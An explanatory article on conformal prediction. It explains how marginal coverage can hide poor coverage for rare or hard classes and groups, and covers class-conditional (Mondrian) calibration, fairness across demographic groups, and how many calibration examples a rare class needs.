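# Conformal coverage guarantees for individual classes and groups

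## What a conformal guarantee promises, and what its average can hide

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns the output of a predictive model into a prediction set, which is a set of candidate answers that contains the true answer with a probability the user picks in advance. For example, a classifier returns a short list of diagnoses for a scan instead of just one, and a model that forecasts a number returns an interval. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues introduced the method in the late 1990s. It has become popular with users of neural networks because the probability holds for any sample size and any model, with no assumption about the shape of the data distribution.

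That probability is an average over all the cases a system may receive. A system with 90% coverage can succeed almost always on common cases and fail almost always on a few rare ones, and the basic method does not prevent this.

### From a score to a prediction set

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction. The user splits the labelled data in two, trains the model on one part and holds out the other as the calibration set. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the procedure with an image classifier. For each image, the network outputs one softmax value per class. These values are positive and add up to one, so they look like probabilities, but they may be badly wrong. The procedure then has four steps.

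1. Choose a conformal score, a number for each pair of input and candidate label that is lower when the label fits the input better. The simplest choice is one minus the softmax value of that label.
2. For each of the n cases in the calibration set, compute the score of the true label.
3. Choose a miscoverage level α, the allowed probability of leaving out the true label. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold.
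4. For a new input, compute the score of every candidate label and put into the prediction set each label that scores at or below the threshold.

With 500 calibration images and α = 0.1, the product is 501 × 0.9 = 450.9, so k is 451. If the 451st lowest score is 0.85, the set includes every label with a softmax value of at least 0.15. For a new photograph to which the network gives 0.62 for fox squirrel, 0.20 for marten and 0.11 for weasel, the set is {fox squirrel, marten}. Easy images usually get one label and confusing images get several. When the calibration set is so small that k exceeds n, the threshold is set to infinity by convention, and every label enters the set. This happens with eight calibration images at α = 0.1, for instance, because k is 9.

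Only the first step depends on the kind of problem. For a numerical forecast, the score can be the distance between the forecast and the true value, and the prediction set is then the forecast plus or minus the threshold.

### Why the coverage holds

The method assumes only that the data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. So are cards dealt without replacement from a shuffled deck, even though they are not independent, since an ace dealt first makes a second ace less likely. If field data follow a different distribution from the calibration data, the assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

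Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* why the threshold shouldn't come from the training cases. The model has probably overfitted to those cases, so their scores run lower than a fresh case's score will, and the threshold comes out too low. A separate calibration set avoids this problem because the score function is fixed before any calibration case enters the computation, so exchangeable cases yield exchangeable scores.

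The proof is short. Let S be the score of the new input paired with its true label, which is unknown at prediction time, and assume for simplicity that no two scores are equal.

- The prediction set contains the true label exactly when S is at or below the threshold, the k-th lowest of the n calibration scores.
- This happens exactly when S is among the k lowest of all n+1 scores, its own included.
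- By exchangeability, S is equally likely to hold any of the n+1 ranks.
- The probability of coverage is therefore k/(n+1). Since k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, this is at least 1−α.

In the example the probability is 451/501, or 90.02%. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the new case. A user who took the 450th score, exactly 90% of the way up the list, would get 450/501, just short of the target. Without ties, coverage cannot exceed 1−α by more than 1/(n+1), so it can be far above the target only when n is tiny.

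The argument does not depend on the quality of the model. If the model is poor, true labels get high scores, so the threshold rises and the sets grow. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the extreme case, in which the scores are random noise and each set is a random sample of the labels, just large enough to reach the coverage target. With a thousand classes and α = 0.1, that means about 900 labels per image. Zeni, Fontana and Vantini (2020), in *Conformal Prediction*, distinguish validity (the error rate is as stated) from efficiency (the sets are small enough to be informative). Sets that always contain every label are perfectly valid but useless. A reported coverage of 90% is therefore no evidence that the model is good, which has to be judged from the sizes of the sets.

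### What the average leaves open

The technical name for the guaranteed quantity is marginal coverage: the probability that the prediction set contains the true label, averaged over all inputs, all classes and all draws of the calibration set. Averaging over calibration sets means that any single one may deliver somewhat more or less than the target. The average over classes is the more serious matter, and a simple identity describes it:

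marginal coverage = sum over all classes of (frequency of the class) × (coverage among cases of that class)

The second factor is the class-conditional coverage. Suppose a class makes up 1% of cases and the prediction sets always leave it out. If coverage in the other 99% of cases is 90.9%, the total is 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 0.909, or 90%. The system meets its 90% guarantee, so an auditor who checks only the total would find nothing wrong.

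The same identity gives the worst case for a class of any frequency. Misses may make up a share α of all cases, and they may all fall in one class. A class with frequency p can then have coverage as low as 1 − α/p, or zero if p is no larger than α. At a 90% target, a class that makes up half of all cases has at least 80% coverage, and one that makes up a fifth has at least 50%. A class that makes up a tenth or less has no guaranteed coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example exactly at this boundary, in which the sets always cover a group containing 90% of people and never cover the remaining 10%.

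Raising the overall target is usually impractical. To ensure 90% coverage for the class with 1% of cases through the marginal guarantee alone, α would have to be 0.001, which means 99.9% coverage overall. For most models, the prediction sets at that level would be too large to use.

How much this matters depends on what the small class is. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) imagine a doctor who relies on prediction sets for head CT scans. The sets contain the actual diagnosis at least 90% of the time, but only because they list common and fairly benign conditions such as concussion. They never include intracranial haemorrhage, which is less common and can be fatal.

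The identity shows only that uneven coverage is possible, but using one threshold for all classes gives a reason to expect it in practice. The coverage of a class is the share of its cases whose true label scores at or below that threshold, and some classes tend to have higher scores than others. Frequent classes supply most of the calibration scores, so they largely determine the threshold. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) concludes that a shared threshold systematically under-covers hard and rare classes.

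Ding and colleagues measured the effect by running split conformal prediction with a 90% target on 50,000 randomly sampled examples from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Marginal coverage was 89.8%. Coverage was 99.2% for flamingos but only 50.8% for water jugs, so the prediction set omitted the correct label for about half of the water jug photographs. The classes are roughly equal in size, so the difference arises because some objects are harder for the classifier, not because they are rarer. Since water jugs are only one class in a thousand, their shortfall lowers marginal coverage by just 0.04 percentage points.

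Water jug and flamingo are striking cases chosen from a thousand classes, but Ding and colleagues also report the average distance between a class's coverage and the 90% target. On ImageNet with the softmax score, it was 5.2 percentage points. The distance hardly changed when they enlarged the calibration set from an average of 10 examples per class to 75. That is to be expected, because more calibration data give a more precise estimate of the shared threshold but don't remove the gaps caused by using one threshold for every class.

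Adaptive prediction sets (APS) use a different score, which adds up the softmax values from the most likely label down to the candidate label. In the same ImageNet experiments, APS halved the average distance to 2.6 points but increased the average set size from 1.9 labels to about 26. APS still does not guarantee coverage for any particular class.

The same weakness appears in skin image classification, where it could harm patients. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) reports results for APS on HAM10K, a dataset of seven skin conditions. The researchers trained five networks, drew ten calibration sets of 500 images for each, and averaged the results. Overall coverage met the target, but the sets over-covered the nevus, or ordinary mole, which is the most frequent class. They under-covered each of the other six conditions,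 including melanoma, for which a clinic needs reliable coverage more than it does for moles.

The problem can arise even when classes are few and common. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2018; conference version 2012) classified messages as spam or legitimate email, with a 5% miscoverage level and 999 calibration messages. Over eight random splits of the data, the error rate averaged 5.75%, reasonably near the target, but it was 3.64% for legitimate email and 9.06% for spam. The error rate also varied with the content of the messages, from 6.70% for those with few dollar signs to 2.86% for those with many. This second comparison concerns group-conditional coverage, which is the coverage among cases in a group specified in advance. The averaging identity applies to groups as it does to classes, provided each case belongs to exactly one group.

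One response is to change the weights in the average. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, study datasets with a few very common classes and many rare ones, and propose a score meant to achieve macro-coverage, in which every class counts equally. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) has the same aim. Macro-coverage gives rare classes far more weight than marginal coverage does, but it is still an average. Pl@ntNet-300K, one of the datasets in the 2025 paper, has 1,081 classes, and macro-coverage could be 90% even if the prediction sets missed 108 of them every time.

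The average also runs over prediction sets of different sizes, so 90% coverage does not mean that sets with a single label are right 90% of the time. Users often make this mistake, and Mehrtens and colleagues found publications that do roughly the same. They give a two-class example in which 90% of the sets contain both labels and the remaining 10% contain only the wrong one. Coverage is 90%, but every single-label set is wrong. Real classifiers tend to do much better than this on their single-label sets, but that comes from how the model ranks easy and hard cases, not from the conformal guarantee.

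### Kinds of conditional validity

If a guarantee on the overall probability of error is not enough, we have to specify which other probability to control. Vovk classifies the options by what we hold fixed when computing the probability of an error: the training data (including the calibration set), the input (which he calls the object), and the label. We can hold any combination of the three fixed, including none, so there are eight kinds of validity.

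- Unconditional: nothing is fixed. This is marginal coverage.
- Training-conditional: coverage given the particular data used for training and calibration.
- Object-conditional: coverage given the exact input.
- Label-conditional: coverage given the true label. This is class-conditional coverage.
- Training- and object-conditional.
- Training- and label-conditional.
- Object- and label-conditional, which Vovk also calls example-conditional.
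- Conditional on all three.

A guarantee that holds with more things fixed implies the corresponding guarantee with fewer fixed, because an average of numbers that are all at least 90% is also at least 90%. So class-conditional coverage for every class implies marginal coverage, but the reverse is not true, as the water jugs show. Group-conditional coverage, which is not listed separately, fixes only a feature of the input, such as whether a photograph was taken at night, so it is weaker than coverage conditional on the whole input.

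Unmodified split conformal prediction provides unconditional validity and, with a large enough calibration set, comes close to training-conditional validity. Label-conditional validity requires changing the method to use a separate threshold for each class.

No useful method can guarantee exact object-conditional validity when inputs practically never repeat. Vovk proves that, without further assumptions on the data, a method with this property at the 90% level must include each label, right or wrong, with a probability of at least 90% at almost every such input. The property may also be an unnatural requirement for photographs. Ding and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper that a picture of a dog always has the label "dog", so once the picture is fixed, the label is no longer random. It makes more sense to fix the label and let the pictures vary.

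A hospital that calibrates its system once and worries about melanoma needs a guarantee that combines two conditions on the list, training-conditional and label-conditional coverage. It wants to know how often the sets will include melanoma when melanoma is present, given the one calibration set it has.

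## A separate threshold for each class: Mondrian conformal prediction

A hospital worried about melanoma can get the label-conditional part of this guarantee by calibrating each diagnosis separately. It sorts the calibration cases by true label and computes one threshold from the melanomas, another from the moles, and so on. Each candidate label must then meet the threshold for its class.

This label-conditional version is the best-known case of Mondrian conformal prediction, which divides the examples into non-overlapping groups and runs conformal prediction separately in each. The method is named after the painter Piet Mondrian, whose best-known paintings are divided into rectangles by black lines. The idea is almost as old as conformal prediction itself, according to *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (Dewolf, 2024), but machine learning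 practitioners have been slower to adopt it than the basic method.

### Cells and how to find them

The user first chooses a taxonomy function, a rule that assigns every pair of input and label to exactly one cell. Vovk lets the rule depend on the training data, so it can use the trained model's output, but the user has to fix it before looking at the calibration cases. Calibration then works as before, but separately within each cell. If a cell holds m calibration cases, its threshold is the ⌈(m+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of their scores, or infinity if that rank exceeds m, which easily happens in small cells. A candidate label enters the prediction set if its score is at or below the threshold of the cell that contains the pair of input and label.

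Vovk writes the same rule with a p-value for each candidate label, a number that is small when the label fits unusually badly compared with other cases in the cell:

p-value = (1 + number of calibration cases in the cell that score at least as high as the candidate) / (1 + number of calibration cases in the cell)

The prediction set includes a label when its p-value is greater than α. This rule always gives the same set as the threshold, but the p-value also shows how close the label was to the cutoff.

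Cells can depend on the input alone, for example on whether a photograph was taken by day or by night. The same threshold then applies to every candidate label for that input. *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman, 2023) illustrates the need for such cells with two samples of numerical data that follow the same trend but have noise with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5. At an 80% target, a single threshold gives every forecast an interval of the same width, which covers all of the first sample but only 60% of the second. Separate thresholds would narrow the intervals for the first sample and widen them for the second. If the samples are not labelled in advance, the user can sort inputs into cells by the model's estimate of how noisy they are.

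When cells depend on the label, a new example's cell is unknown because its true label is unknown. The procedure therefore tests each candidate label as if it were true. To decide whether "melanoma" belongs in the set, it compares the score for melanoma with the scores of the calibration melanomas, and it does the same for "mole" with the calibration moles. Cells can also combine the label with known features. For cells such as "pedestrian at night" and "cyclist by day", the lighting is known, so the procedure varies only the label.

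Label-defined cells are more awkward for numerical forecasts. Suppose a model predicts waiting times and the cells are "under an hour" and "an hour or more". Values on either side of the hour then have different thresholds, so the prediction set may consist of two separate intervals. Dewolf suggests filling the gap between them if the user needs a single interval, but uses only input-defined cells in his experiments.

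### Why coverage holds in every cell

Vovk's Proposition 3 states that, for exchangeable data, the probability of an error given the cell of the new case is at most α. The proof takes the ranking argument for marginal coverage and applies it within one cell. *With Malice Towards None* (Romano, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives a version for demographic groups. The general proof, again assuming that no two scores are equal, is as follows.

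- Pick a cell, and suppose that the new case, with its true label, falls in it together with m of the calibration cases.
- Swapping these m+1 cases among themselves does not change which cases are in the cell. Since the whole dataset is exchangeable, the m+1 cases are exchangeable too, and so are their scores.
- The ranking argument now applies to these m+1 scores. With k = ⌈(m+1)(1−α)⌉, the probability of coverage is k/(m+1), which is at least 1−α. If k is m+1, the threshold is infinite and the set always contains the true label.
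- This holds for whichever calibration cases happen to share the cell, so it also holds on average over them.

The proof uses only the comparison for the true label. Comparisons for the wrong labels affect the size of the set but not its coverage, so testing every candidate label does not weaken the guarantee.

Like marginal coverage, coverage in a cell has an upper limit. Without ties, it exceeds 1−α by at most 1/(m+1), where m is the number of calibration cases in that cell. The proof requires exchangeability only within each cell, which matters when class frequencies change after calibration.

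### An illustrative example

Suppose a vehicle's classifier distinguishes only cars and wheelchair users, and the calibration set contains 960 cars and 40 wheelchair users. The target is 90% coverage (α = 0.1). A pooled threshold is the score at rank 901 of 1,000 (1,001 × 0.9 = 900.9, rounded up). With separate thresholds, the ranks are 865 of 960 for cars (961 × 0.9 = 864.9) and 37 of 40 for wheelchair users (41 × 0.9 = 36.9), also rounded up.

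The scores below are invented. Each is one minus the softmax value of the label. The 901st lowest score in the pool is 0.40, and the scores of 889 cars and 12 wheelchair users are at or below it. The 865th lowest car score is 0.34, and the 37th lowest wheelchair score is 0.85. Either label needs a softmax value of at least 0.60 to enter the set under the pooled threshold. Under separate thresholds, "car" needs at least 0.66 and "wheelchair user" at least 0.15.

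Applied to the 1,000 calibration cases themselves, the two methods could give these prediction sets:

| Method and true class | Only "car" | Only "wheelchair user" | Both labels | Empty set | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 960 cars | 889 | 20 | 0 | 51 | 92.6% |
| Pooled, 40 wheelchair users | 18 | 12 | 0 | 10 | 30.0% |
| Separate, 960 cars | 780 | 95 | 85 | 0 | 90.1% |
| Separate, 40 wheelchair users | 3 | 26 | 11 | 0 | 92.5% |

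The pooled method meets its overall target, but its prediction sets leave out the true class for 28 of the 40 wheelchair users. Using a separate threshold for each class reduces that number to three. For a new case, the guaranteed probability that the set includes the true class is 37/41 (90.2%) for a wheelchair user and 865/961 (90.0%) for a car.

For example, suppose the classifier gives "wheelchair user" a softmax value of 0.20 for an image, so the score is 0.80. Suppose also that six cars and six wheelchair users in the calibration set score at least as high. When the classes are pooled, the p-value is 13/1,001, or about 0.01, and the label is left out of the prediction set. Among wheelchair users alone, the p-value is 7/41, or about 0.17, and the label is included. A softmax value of 0.20 is very low for a correct label in general, but this classifier often gives such values to real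 wheelchair users.

The average set size rises only from 0.94 labels to 1.10, but the effect on cars is large. The label "wheelchair user" now appears in the sets of 180 cars instead of 20, and for 95 of these cars it is the only label. If the vehicle slows down for every possible wheelchair user, it will slow down for nearly a fifth of all cars. A classifier that separated the two classes better would reduce this number, but changing the thresholds can only trade one kind of error for the other. Vovk makes this precise for two-class problems by proving that the pair of p-values for any input lies close to the classifier's ROC curve. For every possible cut-off, this curve plots the share of the first class mistaken for the second against the share of the second mistaken for the first. With 960 calibration cases in one class and 40 in the other, the distance from the curve is at most 0.024.

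### Results on imbalanced data

In Vovk's experiment with email, separate thresholds removed most of the imbalance between the classes. The average error rate fell from 9.06% to 5.15% for spam and rose from 3.64% to 5.10% for legitimate messages, against a target of 5%. The share of messages whose prediction set contained both labels rose from 0.41% to 1.15%. Across the eight random splits, the error rate for spam still ranged from 2.86% to 7.92%, because the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets.

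Löfström, Boström and colleagues (2015) made an early systematic comparison of standard and label-conditional conformal prediction on 32 public datasets with varying degrees of class imbalance. They found that on imbalanced data, standard conformal prediction can be expected to make most of its errors on the minority class. Label-conditional prediction distributed its errors almost in proportion to class frequency, as happens when all classes have the same error rate. A class with 5% of the cases then accounts for about 5% of the errors.

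*A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) gives more extreme figures from drug discovery, where chemists use classifiers to identify promising or dangerous compounds. In one of its datasets, 8% of compounds belong to the toxic class, meaning they failed clinical trials because of toxicity. At a 90% target, the pooled threshold covered only 4.2% of toxic compounds, close to the worst case of zero for a class this rare. Separate thresholds raised coverage to 94.6%, although this figure is imprecise because each test set had only about 28 toxic compounds. How much the prediction sets grow depends on how hard the rare class is to recognise. On Tox21, another toxicity dataset, raising minority-class coverage to 89.4% increased the average set size from 1.12 labels to 1.49.

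On a nearly balanced dataset in the same study, separate thresholds made almost no difference to minority coverage, which was 89.4% before and 89.3% after. Balanced classes can still be undercovered, though, contrary to the paper's conclusion that the problem disappears when the imbalance does. The ImageNet classes are also roughly equal in size, yet a shared threshold covered only half of the water jugs. A more useful condition is that the scores have the same distribution in every cell. Dewolf and colleagues prove that, for independent data, a pooled threshold then gives the intended coverage in each cell. Balanced classes can fail this condition when some are harder than others. Models often learn rare classes less well, so those classes tend to have higher scores, but rarity alone does not violate the condition.

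### Miss rates and different levels for different classes

Under class-conditional coverage, if the true class is "pedestrian", the chance that the prediction set leaves out "pedestrian" is at most α. The method therefore controls the miss rate, or false negative rate, for that class. A set that lists "pedestrian" along with five other classes does not count as a miss, but the guarantee does not cover whether the rest of the system responds correctly to such a set.

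The proof allows α to differ between cells. Someone who considers missing a wheelchair user worse than missing a car could keep 0.1 for cars and choose 0.05 for wheelchair users. The threshold for wheelchair users would then be the 39th lowest of the 40 scores instead of the 37th. Overall coverage is at least the average of the classes' target coverage levels, weighted by class frequency. With 96% cars and 4% wheelchair users, this lower bound is 90.2%.

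Vovk uses spam filtering as an example of when to set unequal levels, because losing a genuine message usually does much more harm than letting some spam through. He suggests classifying a message as spam only if its p-value for "legitimate email" is at or below a chosen level. By Proposition 3, the probability that a genuine message is classified as spam is then at most that level. Engineers often do something similar by picking a cut-off from an estimated ROC curve. The conformal version adds a small correction for the size of the calibration set, which provides the guarantee.

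The application can also determine the classes. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) is about checking whether face photographs meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization. Each criterion has two classes, "compliant" and "violation", and each class has its own threshold. Violations are less common, so with a pooled threshold the compliant photographs could dominate the overall coverage figure.

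### What an excluded label implies

The class-conditional guarantee bounds P(excluded given pedestrian), the probability that the prediction set omits "pedestrian" when one is present. People who use the set usually want the reverse, P(pedestrian given excluded). When a vehicle's prediction set omits "pedestrian", for example, its designers need to know how likely it is that a pedestrian is there anyway. The guarantee does not bound this second probability, which can be very different from the first.

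Bayes' rule connects them:

P(pedestrian given excluded) = (f × a) / (f × a + (1−f) × b)

Here f is the frequency of pedestrians, a is the share of pedestrians whose sets exclude "pedestrian", and b is the share of other cases whose sets exclude it. Suppose that a is 10%, the most the guarantee allows, and b is 80%. On a road where pedestrians make up 1% of cases, the share of exclusions that are wrong is 0.001/(0.001 + 0.792), or about 0.13%. Near a school where they make up 30%, it is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.56), or about 5.1%. The miss rate is the same in both places, but an exclusion near the school is wrong about 40 times as often.

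The guarantee also doesn't constrain b. In this example, exclusion is informative because it is eight times as common for other cases as for pedestrians. Suppose the scores were random noise, so that the sets excluded "pedestrian" in 10% of cases whether or not a pedestrian was there. The miss rate would still be 10%, so the guarantee would still hold. But near the school, the probability of a pedestrian after an exclusion would be 30%, the same as before it. To estimate the risk on a road from the miss rate, designers also need estimates of f and b from data that represent that road.

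The same reversal affects sets that include the label. In the example with cars, separate thresholds put "wheelchair user" into 217 of the 1,000 sets, but only 37 of these (17%) belonged to wheelchair users. The method covers most members of a rare class partly by adding that class's label to many sets where it is wrong.

### Equal coverage for demographic groups

Romano and colleagues applied the same construction to protected groups of people, such as racial groups. Their aim, which they call equalised coverage, is for prediction intervals to contain the true value equally often in every group, for example 90% of the time. They tested the method on a 2016 survey of medical expenditure in the United States, using a neural network to predict how much each person uses health services. The data cover 15,656 people in two groups, white and non-white, with 139 features for each person.

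With a single threshold, every interval had the same width, 2.91 on the logarithmic scale used for the outcome. Coverage was 92.0% for non-white people and 87.1% for white people. Separate thresholds brought coverage to 90.4% and 90.2%, with average widths of 2.74 and 3.15. These figures come from one network trained on both groups. Training a separate network for each group gave slightly wider intervals at the same coverage. A small group can therefore benefit from the whole training set and still have its own threshold.

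Better base models can narrow the gap without separate thresholds. When the researchers trained the network to estimate an upper and a lower bound for each person, a pooled threshold gave coverage of 90.5% and 89.4%. No theorem guarantees this result, so it might not hold on another dataset.

Equal coverage does not make predictions equally useful, since white people in this survey received wider intervals. Romano and colleagues acknowledge that some would call this unfair. They argue that intervals should show where a model is less precise, so that decision-makers can look for the cause and perhaps collect more data or better features. Artificially narrowing the wider intervals would hide the problem. The method also requires each person's group, which the law sometimes forbids decision-makers to use. Romano and colleagues reply that ignoring a protected attribute does not prevent discrimination,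 and that measuring unequal performance requires the attribute.

Another fairness criterion requires equal coverage across groups among people with the same outcome. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) proposes it as an alternative to equalised coverage and finds that the two are generally incompatible. For example, suppose coverage in both groups is 95% for people with low medical use and 80% for those with high use. If 90% of one group and 50% of the other have low use, overall coverage is 93.5% in the first group and 87.5% in the second. Calibrating separately for each combination of group and outcome range, with the same target coverage, would come close to meeting both criteria but would leave fewer calibration cases for each combination.

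Mondrian conformal prediction is limited by its requirement that cells not overlap. An elderly wheelchair user belongs to two groups, but the taxonomy function has to place each case in one cell. An analyst can cross the groups, with one cell for elderly wheelchair users, another for younger ones, and so on. Coverage in these smaller cells implies coverage in each original group, because a group's coverage is the average over its cells. But ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, so 1,000 calibration cases leave less than one per cell on average. At a 90% target, a cell that small gets an infinite threshold. Methods that handle overlapping groups avoid this division, though they need different mathematics.

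## How many examples a rare class needs

When each class has its own threshold, that threshold is set using only the class's own calibration examples, and a rare class may have only a handful. The number it needs depends on the goal. Getting a finite threshold takes the fewest. Being 95% confident that the deployed system reaches its coverage target for one class takes about three times as many, and having that confidence for all classes at once takes more still. Testing the coverage afterwards requires further examples that were not used for calibration.

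### A finite threshold

If a class has m calibration examples and m is below 1/α − 1, its threshold is infinite because the rank ⌈(m+1)(1−α)⌉ exceeds m. Every prediction set then includes the class's label, so the guarantee holds but the label's presence is uninformative.

| Target coverage | α | Minimum examples of the class | Random cases needed, on average, if the class makes up 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
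| 90% | 0.1 | 9 | 9,000 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 99 | 99,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 999 | 999,000 |

Developers can search for extra examples of a rare class instead of relying on random sampling, because the method requires exchangeability only within the class. The extra examples must resemble the ones that will occur in use. A dangerous class usually needs a small α, which requires more examples, so a rare class may need more data than the common ones.

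Ding and colleagues found that separate thresholds give very large prediction sets when classes have close to the minimum number of examples. With an average of 10 calibration examples per ImageNet class and a 90% target, the sets averaged 354 labels, compared with 1.9 for a shared threshold. The calibration examples were a random sample, so roughly a third of the thousand classes would have eight or fewer by chance. The labels of those classes entered every set, which accounts for most of the 354. The average set size fell to 23 labels with 20 examples per class and to 4.2 with 75. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs with 663 classes of very unequal size, the sets still averaged 55 labels with an average of 75 examples per class.

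Aldirawi and Guo (2026) prove in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* that the minimum applies to every deterministic "local" rule, meaning one that sets a group's threshold using only that group's own calibration cases. Below the minimum, no such rule can be both valid for all exchangeable data and reliably informative. The theorem covers any bounded loss that cannot rise as the prediction set grows. If the loss can be as high as B, the minimum is B/α − 1. Leaving out the true label counts as a loss of 1, so B = 1 gives the figures in the table.

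The case of α = 0.1 and eight calibration examples shows how the proof works. Suppose a rule sets a finite threshold t when all eight examples fit their label perfectly. Now take nine cases, eight that fit perfectly and one that scores above t. Shuffle them, calibrate on the first eight and predict the ninth. The odd case comes last with probability 1/9, and then the rule sets the threshold to t and the prediction set misses that case's label. The error rate is at least 11.1%, which is more than the 10% allowed. A valid rule must therefore include the label in every prediction set even after eight perfect examples, which are the most favourable evidence possible.

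Aldirawi and Guo prove a stronger result for rules that ignore the order of the examples and can place the threshold anywhere in a finite interval. With fewer examples than the minimum, such a rule must return the highest threshold whatever the calibration scores are. These results concern the worst case over all exchangeable data, and they don't rule out pooling data across classes or using other information about the class. They also don't apply to randomised rules, but these aren't a helpful alternative. For example, a rule that ignores the input and drops the label from a random 10% of sets has exactly 90% coverage.

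Just above the minimum number of examples, average coverage changes in steps as examples are added. With 18 examples and a 90% target, the threshold is the highest score, and average coverage is 18/19, or 94.7%. With 19 examples, the threshold is still the 18th-lowest score, so average coverage is 18/20, exactly 90%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives a general formula for the surplus over the target. Aldirawi and Guo show that when every case has a distinct score, no valid deterministic rule that ignores the order of the examples can avoid this surplus in the worst case.

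### What one calibration set delivers

A finite threshold computed from a few examples may still be far from the right one. The class-conditional guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, but a deployed system has only one. The system's realised coverage for a class is the share of future cases of that class whose prediction sets contain the true label. If the examples are independent and no scores are tied, we can calculate how this share varies between calibration sets.

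- Replace each calibration score by the share of all cases in the class that score at or below it. Whatever the model, these shares behave like random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1.
- The realised coverage is the share that belongs to the threshold. It is therefore the k-th smallest of m such random numbers, where k is the threshold's rank.
- The k-th smallest is below some value c exactly when at least k of the m numbers are below c. Each number is below c with probability c, so the chance of this is an ordinary binomial probability.
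- The distribution with these probabilities is the Beta distribution with parameters k and m+1−k. Its mean is k/(m+1), as in the ranking argument, and its variance is roughly α(1−α)/(m+2).

Ding and colleagues work out the case of a class with 10 examples and α = 0.1, where the threshold is the highest of the 10 scores. Realised coverage falls below 80% only if all 10 examples come from the easiest 80% of the class, which has probability 0.8¹⁰, or 0.107. In a system with 100 such classes, about 11 would have coverage below 80%, even though the guarantee holds for all of them.

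The same calculation gives the following figures for a 90% target:

| Examples of the class | Rank of threshold | Average coverage | Chance of coverage below 85% | Chance of coverage below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90.9% | 19.7% | 10.7% |
| 20 | 19 | 90.5% | 17.6% | 6.9% |
| 50 | 46 | 90.2% | 11.2% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 91 | 90.1% | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| 200 | 181 | 90.0% | 1.5% | below 0.01% |

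*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the standard guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often calibration leaves coverage too low. Average coverage hardly changes across the rows of the table, but the chance of a serious shortfall varies greatly.

In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) object to common practice because of this variation. They trained a classifier on 10,000 microscope images of colon tissue to distinguish nine tissue types, two of them associated with colorectal cancer. They then calibrated it many times, using a separate set of 10, 50 or 200 images each time and one threshold for all nine types. Average coverage was above the 90% target, as the theory requires, but 19% of the 10-image sets gave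 coverage below 85%, close to the 19.7% in the table. They report that such shortfalls disappeared only with 200 images.

Kladny and colleagues argue that the usual guarantee describes a user who recalibrates with fresh data before each round of predictions. A hospital is more likely to calibrate once and keep the threshold for thousands of patients. If an unlucky calibration set lowers coverage, it stays low for all of these patients, however many the hospital sees. Kladny and colleagues worry that, because the guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size, inexperienced clinicians may rely on sets that are too small.

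The objection applies even more strongly to separate thresholds. Kladny and colleagues used the whole calibration set to compute one threshold for all nine tissue types. If we divided 200 images evenly among the types, each would have about 22, and the chance that a given type's coverage falls below 85% would be much closer to the value in the second row of the table than to the value in the last.

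The theory of conformal prediction predicted these results almost exactly. Average coverage can be useful to a manufacturer whose product many hospitals calibrate independently, because about 90% of sets across all the hospitals would contain the true label. But it doesn't help the patients of a hospital whose calibration set gives low coverage. It would be better to choose the threshold so that coverage at a given hospital is unlikely to be too low.

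### Coverage with a stated confidence

Vovk gives a guarantee with two parameters, one for the calibration set and one for future cases. A method is (E, δ)-valid if, with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set, realised coverage is at least 1−E. If the threshold is the k-th lowest of n independent scores, the condition is:

P(B ≤ n−k) ≤ δ

Here B is the number of successes in n independent trials, each with success probability E, and n−k is the number of calibration scores above the threshold. Vovk states the result for a whole calibration set, but it also applies to one class if n is the number of calibration examples in that class.

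The fewest examples suffice when the threshold is the highest calibration score. Then n−k is zero, and the condition becomes:

(1−E)^n ≤ δ

For 99% coverage with 95% confidence, we need 0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n must be at least 299. The minimum is 2,995 for 99.9% coverage and 29 for 90% coverage. Each is about three times the number needed for a finite threshold.

However, the highest score is a fragile threshold because one unusually hard or mislabelled example can raise it and make the prediction sets much larger. With 473 examples, the second highest score gives 99% coverage with 95% confidence, so a developer can use extra data to get smaller sets. The exact binomial condition also requires far fewer examples than Vovk's simpler version, which uses Hoeffding's inequality and would need nearly 15,000 for the same guarantee.

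A developer can compute the required number of examples before collecting any data, as *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) notes. If the number is already fixed, the developer can adjust the rank instead. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a way to do this, the small-sample Beta correction, which sets the rank so that the one deployed predictor meets its coverage target with the requested confidence. For a class with 50 examples and a target of 90% coverage with 95% confidence, the correction raises the rank from the usual 46 to 49. This raises average coverage to 96% and makes the prediction sets larger. A variant gives the same kind of guarantee for the coverage measured over a fixed number of future cases.

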